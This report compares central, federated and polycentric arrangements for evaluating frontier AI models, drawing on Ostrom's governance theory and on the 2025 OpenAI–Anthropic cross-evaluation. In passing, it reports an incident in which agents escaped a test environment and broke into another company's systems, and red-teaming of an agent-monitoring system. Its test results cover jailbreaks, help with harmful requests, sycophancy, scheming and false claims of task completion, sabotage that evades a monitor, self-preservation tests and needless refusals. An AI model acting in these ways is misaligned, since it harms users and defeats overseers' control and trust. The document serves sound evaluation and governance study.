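# Decentralised and federated arrangements for evaluating and reporting on frontier AI models

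## What is evaluated, who evaluates it, and how authority can be divided

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator, who runs the test, can be the company that built the model, another developer, a government institute or an independent organisation. Developers use the results to decide what protections a model needs before release. Governments use them to learn what the technology can do, and outsiders use them to check developers' claims.

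Separate bodies in several countries test the same frontier AI models, mostly on terms each has negotiated with the developer. One public authority could replace them, or they could form closer ties while staying separate. Comparing these arrangements requires knowing the steps of an evaluation, because some body has to control each one.

### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* covers the first year of the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. It describes how an evaluator would test, for example, whether a new model could help an unskilled attacker break into computer networks.

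The evaluator works backwards from a harm, mapping how a capability, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, could lead to it. The evaluator then uses this map to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that signals a potentially severe risk and should trigger some protective action. The institute aimed to decide in advance which results would count as crossing the threshold. The evaluation should also reflect the kind of attacker. If the concern is novices, the prompts should read like theirs, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded sessions between novices and AI systems.

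The institute relied heavily on "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden item in a target computer system. It found that scores differ greatly between areas of cyber security, so a model that fails at one kind of attack may still be useful for another. It also needed baselines, which are scores from people or earlier models on the same tasks, because a raw score is hard to interpret on its own. Because a model may arrive shortly before its release, the institute wrote and approved its methods and drafted the report before it had access to the model.

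Once the developer gives the evaluator access to the model, the evaluator tries to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model that fails at first may succeed with a better prompt, with further training on similar tasks, with its safeguards switched off, or inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it try again. The institute did not claim to come close to the most that a determined attacker could draw out. An evaluator that tunes its prompts on the same tasks it later scores will also overestimate the model's ability, so the institute kept the two sets of tasks separate.

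Scoring a flag challenge is simple, because the model either finds the flag or does not. Partial marks for intermediate steps show how close a failing model came to succeeding. Open-ended written answers need a marking scheme, applied by a human expert or a second AI model. The institute calibrated its automatic graders against human experts' marks.

How deeply the institute tests a model depends on the results. It described a light, automated tier that takes one to two weeks, including the report. A worrying result leads to a standard tier, which takes another week or two and includes manual work. A large jump in capability leads to several weeks of expert probing, sometimes with trials that measure how much the model helps human volunteers.

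The evaluator then reports to the developer, ideally before release, and often to the public. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says this report should disclose the system tested, the tools it had, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. Even a full report has limits, and in its first year the British institute thought the science was too young for any evaluation to certify a system as safe.

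### Access, and who controls it

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to the model into levels. At the lowest level, the evaluator has no access before release and can test only the public product, too late to inform the release decision. Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but not see the model's internals. It can also include a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a switch that turns off the safety filters. Grey-box access shows the evaluator the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text and some of its internal activations, and lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access shows all the internals,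 including every activation and the gradients, which are the signals that training uses to adjust the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for material around the model such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

Deeper access can reduce false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. A behaviour that occurs once in a hundred thousand answers has about a one per cent chance of appearing in a thousand samples. An evaluator who can read the underlying probabilities can estimate performance more directly, and one who can train the model further may bring out a hidden behaviour. Developers have reason to hesitate, because a skilled outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities alone, and an evaluator who serves several companies may carry know-how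 from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of these risks, for instance with an interface that runs white-box tools while the model stays on the developer's servers.

Access also includes time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, according to Charnock and colleagues. Judging by the British institute's estimates, a week is enough for little more than the lightest tier of testing.

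In practice, the developer decides almost all of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* says third-party access remains "dependent on developer discretion". This is true even for a government body. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

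A newer form of access is the embedded assessment, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, define as one that gives outsiders much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee has. They date the first to March 2026, when one staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had six days on site and could not query the model involved.

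In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The terms OpenAI announced in November were narrower. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the needs of each evaluation. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessing team and chooses which employees they may speak to. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

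The evaluators did win some protection. Apollo Research placed six people inside OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect readers of the reports, but they do not help Apollo see what OpenAI has withheld from it.

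### Who evaluates frontier models in late 2026

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. OpenAI combines automated tests with expert review, and Google DeepMind has specialist teams that try to break its models' safeguards. In-house teams can test throughout training and fix what they find. But they are also judging their own employer's product, and OpenAI says a reason it brings in outsiders is to protect against "self-confirmation". Developers have occasionally tested each other's models.

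Governments run their own institutes, and Britain's is a leading example. The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither country's arrangement is compulsory. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework the White House completed in August for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary.

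METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are independent research organisations that test for particular dangers, such as models that deceive their developers. Gray Swan (2026), a commercial security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models privately for developers and in December launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, or standardised tests. The company says that it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full control over the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with the chip maker NVIDIA, so it is less clearly independent of the wider industry than of developers.

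Laws have begun to create demand for outside evaluators. An Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules, and the European code commits its signatories to using qualified external evaluators.

### Six functions that different bodies can hold

Oversight includes at least six functions, though people often speak of it as one thing that a body either has or lacks. Suppose a developer has finished a model with strong chemistry skills, and the authorities want to know whether it would help someone make a weapon.

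| Function | What its holder does | Possible holder in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting methods | Defines the risk, the tasks, the scoring and the thresholds | A government measurement centre |
| Running tests | Obtains access, elicits the model's abilities and scores them | A private laboratory |
| Approving evaluators | Judges who is competent and independent enough to test | An accreditation body |
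| Pooling reports | Collects results and incidents from many sources and looks for patterns | A neutral clearing house |
| Deciding on release | Permits, delays or refuses the release | The developer |
| Imposing penalties | Fines or otherwise punishes those who break the rules | A court |

Existing arrangements combine some of these functions and separate others. The chemistry test DualChem came out of a partnership between CAISSI and the company Scale AI, and Scale then ran about 30 models through its 600 questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A private firm thus helped set the method and also ran the tests, but neither partner gained any say over whether a model is released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful events as separate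 instruments. It adds that existing regulators could act on what a reporting system uncovers, which would keep the pooling of reports separate from enforcement.

Formal authority to evaluate a model is worth little without the means to do so. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, money and model access needed to run it. The researchers examined twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa. When African teams designed the test but depended on others for the means to run it, the researchers rated the teams' independence as at most partial. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions. Still, the same weakness affects any evaluator that needs a developer's permission to begin.

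### Central, federated and polycentric arrangements

The last two functions differ from the rest because they bind other people. A body has an executive role if it can exercise either function over others, by refusing a release or ordering a correction, or by imposing a penalty. A developer that holds back its own model has no executive role in this sense.

In a central arrangement, one body has an executive role over all the developers in its territory and holds most of the other functions too. In a federated arrangement, the members keep their own authority and data, run their own tests, and give a common body a limited set of tasks, typically setting methods and pooling reports. A common body that cannot command its members is only a coordinating body.

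An arrangement is polycentric, a term associated with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, when several formally independent bodies make decisions in the same field and take account of one another under shared rules. A federation qualifies as long as its members can still reach and publish their own conclusions, but two institutes that test the same model without knowing about each other do not.

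Approving evaluators is the hardest function to place. Whoever approves them does not give orders to developers, but if a law like the one in Illinois accepted audits only from evaluators on an approved list, whoever kept the list would have power over the evaluators and, through them, over the developers.

### What separation offers and what it costs

Separate evaluators can correct each other's mistakes, and if one fails, the others can still report. According to the news aggregator Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, CAISSI has no permanent head and has published none of its regular assessments since Congress began asking about the halt in August. If it had been the only evaluator, public testing would have stopped. Separate test sets are also useful because developers may train models, deliberately or not, on widely circulated questions.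 Scale kept the DualChem questions private for that reason.

The drawbacks of using several separate evaluators are just as concrete. Each evaluator negotiates its own access and takes up the developer's staff time. An odd result from one laboratory may look like noise until someone compares it with similar results from others, which will not happen if the reports are kept separate. Developers can also play evaluators off against one another. In the extreme case, known as evaluator shopping, a developer picks the evaluator most likely to pass its model. In the November agreements, OpenAI set different terms for each of four evaluators, none of which could speak for the others. The agreements do not show evaluator shopping, and even critics of the terms called the four evaluators credible.

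A single public authority would avoid much of this. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on one developer's policy proposals, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories and that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors built from scratch. It considers the backstop, the legal consequence that gives the other duties force, the hardest part of such a scheme to work out.

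An intermediate option is a common body without executive powers. It could reduce repeated work by arranging for members to recognise each other's results, pool evaluators' reports, and keep a list of acceptable evaluators so that developers can't shop for lenient ones. Each of these services would also make members more dependent on the body. After a serious accident, a government that wanted to give someone the power of refusal might choose the common body because it would already have the methods, the data and the list of evaluators.

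## What polycentric governance theory claims and when it expects many centres to work

The idea of polycentric government came out of an argument about American cities. In the mid-twentieth century, reformers wanted to merge the many municipalities, counties and special districts that shared each metropolitan area. Critics of this arrangement called it a "crazy-quilt pattern" and recommended a single dominant centre, which some nicknamed "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) argued instead that many governments could form an orderly system if they competed, made agreements with one another and had somewhere to settle disputes. They thought observation was needed to tell whether a particular set of governments did so.

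The case for keeping the evaluators of frontier models separate rests on a similar claim, so it inherits the same conditions.

### The case against one big government

The article, reprinted thirty years later in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), starts from how far the effects of a public service reach. A playground benefits a neighbourhood, while smog covers a region. A government that is too small cannot control the problem, as in Pasadena, which had severe smog but governed too small an area to stop it. A government that is too large is slow to notice local needs, and may take two or three years to improve a street even when the residents are paying. The right size therefore differs between services. The authors judged size by control over the problem, efficiency, representation of the people affected and local self-determination, and they acknowledged that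 these criteria can conflict. They thought a large government suited harbours, airports and imported water, but they declined to say in advance whether one government or many would perform better overall.

They also distinguished paying for a service from producing it. After Lakewood, California, became a city in 1954, Los Angeles County expanded a system in which new cities bought services by contract. A city could buy from the county, a neighbouring city or a private firm, or do the work itself. The county sold policing at a fixed price per patrol car on continuous duty, including support services.

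A government could buy evaluations of AI models in the same way, without owning a laboratory. But the Lakewood cities had strong reasons to want good policing, whereas a developer that pays for an evaluation may care more about passing it. The paper also warned that competition works poorly when buyers cannot measure what they buy, because sellers may then compete through side-payments. The quality of an evaluation is much harder to measure than the number of hours a patrol car is on duty.

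Competition also works only for services whose effects stay mostly within the buyer's boundaries. A town that makes its factories cut pollution puts them at a disadvantage to factories in the next town, and each town can excuse its own inaction by pointing to the others. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors wanted governmental arrangements for such cases that covered everyone affected, with sanctions if necessary. They had seen one form of this in southern California, where water agencies pumping from the same underground basins took their disputes to the state courts. The courts settled each case and left the agencies to run themselves.

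### Why independent centres need shared rules

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, later conceded that the article had seriously neglected the general rules under which separate governments deal with one another. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, he defined a polycentric order as one whose members act independently and adjust to each other within a general system of rules. Traders in a market, for example, act independently, but they can trade only because the law protects property and someone enforces contracts.

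He listed three conditions for such a system to perform efficiently. Its units must match the scale of the effects they deal with, cooperate where joint work benefits them all, and have another body to resolve their conflicts. He also thought the system would last only if no single group of decision makers dominated all the others. A rule that binds a weak member but not a strong one does not meet that requirement.

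A polycentric order can sustain itself only if people have reasons to set up new organisations, enforce the rules and revise them when circumstances change. Among AI evaluators, this would mean that new laboratories could enter the field and that evaluators could complain when a developer broke a commitment and replace outdated tests. The rules would have to specify what a developer must disclose, who may publish and who settles a disputed result. Apollo Research secured the right to publish unfavourable findings in its own contract with OpenAI. A shared rule would give every evaluator that right without a negotiation.

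Vincent Ostrom did not think a single chain of command would avoid these difficulties. Officials at the top have limited time and knowledge, and subordinates tend to tell them what they want to hear. As information is lost or distorted on its way up, officials lose control over what happens below. This is an argument against relying on one institute's account of a model, but it applies equally to a large evaluator within a polycentric system.

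The theory allows centres to differ in rank. Baldwin (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, describes nested tiers in which decision makers at every level coordinate under shared rules. A higher tier can therefore exist without directing everything the lower tiers do.

### What the police studies found

Elinor Ostrom tested the reformers' claim that bigger governments would be more efficient. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments of different sizes that served similar neighbourhoods, first in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis. Other researchers repeated the studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville. The teams used several indicators of performance, since the number of arrests alone is a poor measure of neighbourhood safety. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller departments in similar neighbourhoods.

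A wider study of 80 metropolitan areas found that many police departments worked in each area, but two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. The most technically efficient departments in areas with many forces produced more from given inputs than the most efficient departments in areas with few.

Policing was more efficient where many departments handled direct services such as patrol but only a few organisations ran support services such as radio communications and crime laboratories. Patrol gains more from knowledge of the area than a laboratory does, and less from size. A crime laboratory needs specialised equipment and staff that a small department would seldom use, so it makes sense for departments to share one.

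Evaluation has a similar mix of tasks. A secure computing facility is expensive, but several evaluators could share one without merging their teams, which would still devise their own attacks on a model.

The police research is good evidence against the assumption that overlapping authorities must be wasteful, but it is less certain that the findings apply to frontier AI. The researchers compared existing departments instead of assigning neighbourhoods to them at random, and they studied a service that residents see often and can complain about. If an AI evaluator misses a rare but catastrophic ability, nobody may notice for years, so the evaluator would lose few clients for poor work.

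### Lessons from shared fisheries and irrigation systems

Elinor Ostrom then turned to common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater, from which it is hard to exclude people and where one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and found many groups that had managed such resources well by themselves, although many economists had expected users to ruin them unless a government or a private owner took control. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 (72 per cent) performed well, compared with about 40 per cent of government-run systems.

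Laboratory experiments helped to explain when groups fail. In one, eight people could each invest tokens in a private market or in a shared resource that paid less the more it was used. Standard theory predicted that selfish players would put a total of 64 tokens into the shared resource, although the group would earn much more if they put in 36. Players who could not communicate invested even more than 64. In later experiments, letting players talk reduced overuse, even though nothing they said was binding. This gives some reason to bring rival developers together, but eight people playing for small sums had much less at stake than companies competing for a market.

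Ostrom first looked for particular rules that all the successful groups shared, but the rules varied too much. Her team recorded 27 kinds of rule on who could use a resource and 112 on what users could do. She then looked for broader regularities, which she called design principles. Successful groups had clear boundaries around both the resource and its users. Their rules suited local conditions and required contributions in proportion to benefits. Most of the people affected by the rules could help to change them, and the government recognised the group's right to make its own rules. The remaining principles concern monitoring, sanctions, disputes and links to larger systems. A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the principles as an explanation of success and failure.

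Monitoring worked when the monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. A fisher who checks a neighbour's catch protects their own. AI developers also have some interest in monitoring each other, since a serious accident at one company could bring public anger and new laws upon all of them. But a developer cannot watch a rival's training run the way a fisher can watch a boat, and it has commercial reasons to keep rivals from seeing its own. The people who would suffer most from a failure are also mostly outside the industry. A monitor that answered only to developers would not represent them, so this principle applies to AI only if evaluators also answer to the public.

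Graduated sanctions start small and increase if someone keeps breaking the rules. They keep people in the group after an honest mistake and let them see that others are also obeying. They would suit late incident reports or missing details about test conditions, but not irreversible harms such as the release of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that allow anyone to run it), because a warning for the first offence would come too late. Small penalties might also have little effect on a company that expects to earn billions from releasing a model early.

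Fast, cheap ways to resolve conflict carry over more easily to AI evaluation. An evaluator and a developer may disagree about whether a worrying answer came from the model or from a badly designed test. A panel could rerun the test within days, while a court case might outlast the model's commercial life. The panel would need members whom both sides accept, and access to the model.

Nested units also suit evaluation, because some tests depend on local language or law while others concern dangers that cross borders. A local evaluator could check a model's advice on a country's medicines, and an international group could maintain methods for testing whether models help people make weapons. Each level needs enough authority and money to do its part.

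The remaining principles include clear boundaries, which are easier to set among about five leading developers than in a fishery open to thousands of boats, though a newcomer or a foreign company could still fall outside the arrangement. It is less clear what shared resource the group is protecting. Any number of people can read test results without using them up. A set of secret test questions is more like a fishery, because each leak makes it less useful to every evaluator. Public trust can also be depleted, but it cannot be counted the way fish can.

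### Conditions for a working polycentric system

Systems with several levels of government are more complex than small communities managing one resource, so Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby, two natural resource researchers, built a model of what larger systems need. They argued that a system is polycentric if it has several independent centres that take account of one another, but that it needs more than this to work well.

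Carlisle and Gruby added conditions that enable a polycentric system to work well. The centres should use a variety of rules and operate at different levels, and their authority should extend as far as the problem does. General rules should govern their behaviour. They also need links that let them deliberate and learn, and ways to hold decision makers to account and resolve conflict. If these conditions hold, the system should adapt better to change, fit the problem more closely and be less likely to fail everywhere at once. The last benefit comes from redundancy, because when one centre makes a mistake, another may have chosen differently.

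Carlisle and Gruby also examined a case in Palau, a small Pacific island state, where Carlisle spent seven months and interviewed 103 people. Customary chiefs, elected state officials, national authorities and conservation groups all helped govern the reef fishery. This arrangement had many polycentric features but did not deliver all the expected benefits. Carlisle and Gruby concluded that moving decisions from a community to higher levels can weaken compliance if the new authorities lack the means to carry out their rules. An evaluation network could have the same problem if it replaced a working local arrangement with an underfunded international one.

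### Three evaluators and one flaw

Redundancy helps only under some decision rules. Suppose a model has a flaw, and each of three evaluators independently has a 0.6 probability of detecting it. An evaluator that misses the flaw passes the model.

In a simple example, three evaluators each have a 0.4 probability of missing a flaw in a model, independently of one another. If all three must pass the model before release, it is released with the flaw only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. If the developer needs only one pass, the model is released with the flaw unless all three detect it. The probability is then 1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 0.784, almost twice the risk with a single evaluator.

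| Rule for release | Flaw slips through if results are independent | Flaw slips through if results are perfectly correlated |
|---|---:|---:|
| The only evaluator must pass the model | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| All three must pass it | 0.064 | 0.400 |
| At least two of three must pass it | 0.352 | 0.400 |
| One pass out of three is enough | 0.784 | 0.400 |

Perfectly correlated evaluators always reach the same result, so three of them catch no more flaws than one. Real evaluators would fall somewhere between the two columns. If their results were identical in half of all cases and independent in the other half, a rule requiring all three to pass the model would let the flaw through with probability 0.232. This is better than using one evaluator, but the improvement is half what three independent evaluators would give.

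Evaluators' results become correlated when they use the same questions, prompts or restricted access. Three organisations with separate owners and budgets could all miss a behaviour because the developer gave them the same version of the model for the same week. A common method reduces the difference between strict and lenient evaluators, but it also leads them to miss the same problems. One compromise is to require a shared minimum set of tests and let each evaluator add its own.

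Requiring every evaluator to pass a model would also hold up some sound models. If each of three evaluators wrongly fails a sound model one time in ten, again independently, the rule would hold up about 27 per cent of sound models. Any one evaluator could also block a release with a badly designed test, so developers would need a quick way to appeal. A weaker rule could let developers release a model after one pass but require them to publish every result. The probability that at least one public report mentions the flaw would then be 0.936.

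### When choice becomes evaluator shopping

Evaluator shopping is dangerous under the one-pass rule. If a developer can try five independent evaluators, the probability that the flawed model passes at least one rises to 0.922. A developer that already knows which evaluator is lenient can do better still, and may need to try only that one.

Developers can shop for a lenient evaluator when evaluators differ in strictness, developers choose among them, one favourable result is enough, and unfavourable results stay private. Changing any of these conditions makes shopping harder. For example, a public body could assign evaluators, or developers could be required to register each evaluation before it begins, so that abandoned evaluations stay on record. Evaluators that depend on developers' fees also have a reason to become more lenient to keep clients, and evidence from other kinds of auditing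 is relevant to this problem.

A developer can choose an evaluator for its expertise without shopping for a favourable result. A developer worried about biological weapons needs evaluators who know biology, and a specialist with a narrow remit may do better work than a generalist. The choice becomes a problem when the developer presents a narrow test as a broad one. A developer also has reason to shop only if a pass matters. Where evaluation is voluntary, it may release its model after any result or without an evaluation, and no rule for combining results will prevent that.

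### Objections to many centres

Formally independent centres can have very unequal power. In *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019), Tiffany Morrison and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to this. They distinguish between the formal power to make rules, the practical discretion of those who carry them out, and the power to define the problem. A frontier developer has all three to some degree. It sets the terms of access to its models, its staff interpret those terms day to day, and its account of which dangers matter influences what others test.

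Los Angeles is an older example of how control over something essential can end a neighbour's independence. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors recount that the city built the first great aqueduct into the region and then made adjoining areas join the city if they wanted its water. Opposition grew until new projects could proceed only by consent, and several cities formed a joint water district. The neighbours were strong enough together to change the terms. A few non-profit evaluators without a legal right of access to models would be much weaker, unless governments backed them. A defender of polycentric government can reply that such a case fails the theory's own conditions because one centre dominates, but the evaluators would still be in the same weak position.

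Coordination also takes time and money, and more of both as more bodies join, because members must compare methods and agree on how to describe a result. The police studies partly address this concern, since the departments they covered seldom duplicated each other's work and shared expensive services. But avoiding conflict has drawbacks too. In southern California, Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors observed local officials negotiating in secret and playing down their differences because they feared an open dispute would bring in a higher authority. Evaluators who hid their disagreements in this way would lose much of the benefit of being separate, since those disagreements are often what readers most need to see.

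Unclear accountability is harder to fix. After a failure, the developer can point to the evaluator, the evaluator to its limited access, and the government to the tests being voluntary. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that different actors hold the abilities to build, check and stop frontier systems, and that no structure connects them. They propose a written record for each consequential decision that names who made it, who challenged it beforehand and what happened afterwards. This record would let several bodies share the work without hiding who chose to release the model. The researchers acknowledge that it would not by itself give anyone outside the company power to stop the release.

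The case for central authority is strongest where one weak member can harm everyone, even if results are good on average. If four developers delay a dangerous system and a fifth releases it, the four may achieve little by waiting and lose customers. Even the original theory of polycentric government calls for binding decisions in such cases, so it is compatible with a backstop regulator or court. However, a national regulator cannot command a company outside its jurisdiction. A single worldwide authority could, but only if the states with frontier developers agreed to obey it.

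Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp considered this choice at the international level in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Drawing on the history of other international regimes, they argued that a central body could have more political influence and avoid the expense of duplicated work. It could also deter forum shopping, in which a state or company takes its business to the most favourable institution. This resembles evaluator shopping. They noted, however, that a choice of forum can sometimes be useful, for example when one institution is deadlocked.

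However, a central body may be slow to adapt to a fast-changing technology and hard to replace if its founders design it badly. Strict rules can also keep important countries from joining, while weak rules let everyone in but achieve little. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist in the meantime and recommended monitoring whether the separate institutions were organising themselves or failing to deal with the problem.

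They wrote before governments had set up institutes to test frontier models, and their evidence comes mainly from treaties and international organisations. Their argument is therefore more useful for identifying the trade-offs than for settling them in the case of evaluation. A common test method is easier to reverse than a treaty, and a country can adopt it without taking orders from a central body.

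### How recent work on AI uses the theory

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Elinor Ostrom's design principles to organisations in which people work alongside AI agents, systems that pursue goals with some independence. His starting point is the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that divides a change in average performance into two parts. One comes from competition between groups and the other from competition within them:

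average fitness × change in average performance = Cov(group fitness, group performance) + average within-group Cov(individual fitness, individual performance)

Here "fitness" means how far a group or individual spreads its way of working, and "Cov", or covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If selfish members do best within a team but cooperative teams do best against other teams, the two terms have opposite signs. Harré treats rules such as graduated sanctions as changes to the payoffs, which can make cooperation advantageous within the group as well. He adds separate terms for AI agents and for their interactions with people.

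The model shows how a sanction could work in a system that meets its assumptions. Harré illustrates it with case studies, including one of algorithmic trading firms, but he studies the rules inside organisations. He does not compare separate evaluators with a central authority, so a government cannot use his results to choose between them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues coded fifty older mechanisms, including the football referee and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, against their questions about who can say no. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This supports their advice to start small, and they hold that governance theory leads separately to the same conditions for control. But well-known mechanisms are mostly ones that lasted, so a fair test would also need to include single rules that failed.

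Researchers could more directly test the part of the theory that matters most for evaluation. They could plant known flaws in some models, mix these with ordinary ones, and give them all to several evaluators without saying which are which. This would show how often each evaluator finds a flaw and how often they all miss the same one, which were both assumed in the three-evaluator example. They could then compare evaluators who share methods with evaluators who do not. The experiment would be expensive, and anyone who built a convincingly dangerous model for it would have to keep that model secure.

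## Developers testing each other's models and sharing findings

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI called it the first major exercise of its kind between laboratories. Competition gives a developer extra reasons to look hard for faults in a rival's model, but also some reasons to report them badly.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

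*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's tests. OpenAI (2025) published its own results the same day, 27 August.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
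| Main behaviours | Helping with misuse, needless refusals, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Obeying the operator's rules, resisting jailbreaks, making up facts, scheming |

All six models were already on the market. Each company had black-box access to the other's models through the public application programming interface (API) that software developers use, so the results don't cover consumer products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models that would have interfered with the tests. Access was slightly unequal because OpenAI could quote Claude's written reasoning, while Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

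In Anthropic's largest test, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 invented situations and played the user in conversations with the model being tested, each lasting dozens of turns. It worked from 250 short instructions, including one to pose as a partner in a wealth management firm that wanted to move its clients into high-fee investments. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations without being given the tested model's name, unless the conversation itself revealed it. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

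GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including ones about bombs, drugs and attacks on sporting events, when their standing instructions encouraged cooperation. A direct question was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, often did as well as Anthropic's best models or better. It also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 per cent of conversations, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In some conversations, a model eventually encouraged a simulated user's delusions.

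OpenAI's tests also had mixed results. Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores at keeping a secret password from users who tried to trick them into revealing it. The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. One of the most effective disguises was to put the question in the past tense, which got both Claude models to explain which tactics for promoting racism had worked historically. On factual questions, with web browsing switched off, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. As a result, they made fewer false statements than o3 and o4-mini, which answered more questions.

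The scheming tests, which OpenAI designed with Apollo Research, put models in 13 staged situations where deception would help them. In one, the model was given an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and overall Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differed very little.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and OpenAI's models struggled with the way it handled tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of conversations. In a test of whether a model could carry out sabotage without a monitoring model noticing, Claude succeeded considerably more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this gap to their software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's method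 could also unintentionally skew results, because its testers had found some of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models and then replayed them unchanged to Claude, which may have had other weaknesses.

The scores are out of date, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports appeared, but the reports are still useful evidence of how the two companies behaved as testers. OpenAI's automatic grader had marked some of Claude's acceptable answers to jailbreak prompts as failures. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI said that grader errors caused most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini on that test. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. Both companies thus published findings that helped a competitor, but no release depended on the results, and each company knew that the other was about to publish too.

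OpenAI said it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic found, although some of the scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, were outside OpenAI's usual priorities. Anthropic said that the results taught it about limitations in its own models and that testing OpenAI's models helped it improve its tests.

OpenAI thought more standardised test software would make future rounds easier. Bowman and colleagues were less keen to repeat the exercise in the same form. They expected close coordination with other developers to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because it takes a lot of organising and often requires experience with unfamiliar models. They saw more promise in publishing test materials for anyone to use, as Anthropic has done with its sabotage and blackmail tests. Open materials reach more evaluators than a private arrangement between two companies, but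 they do not give evaluators access to a rival's model with its filters relaxed.

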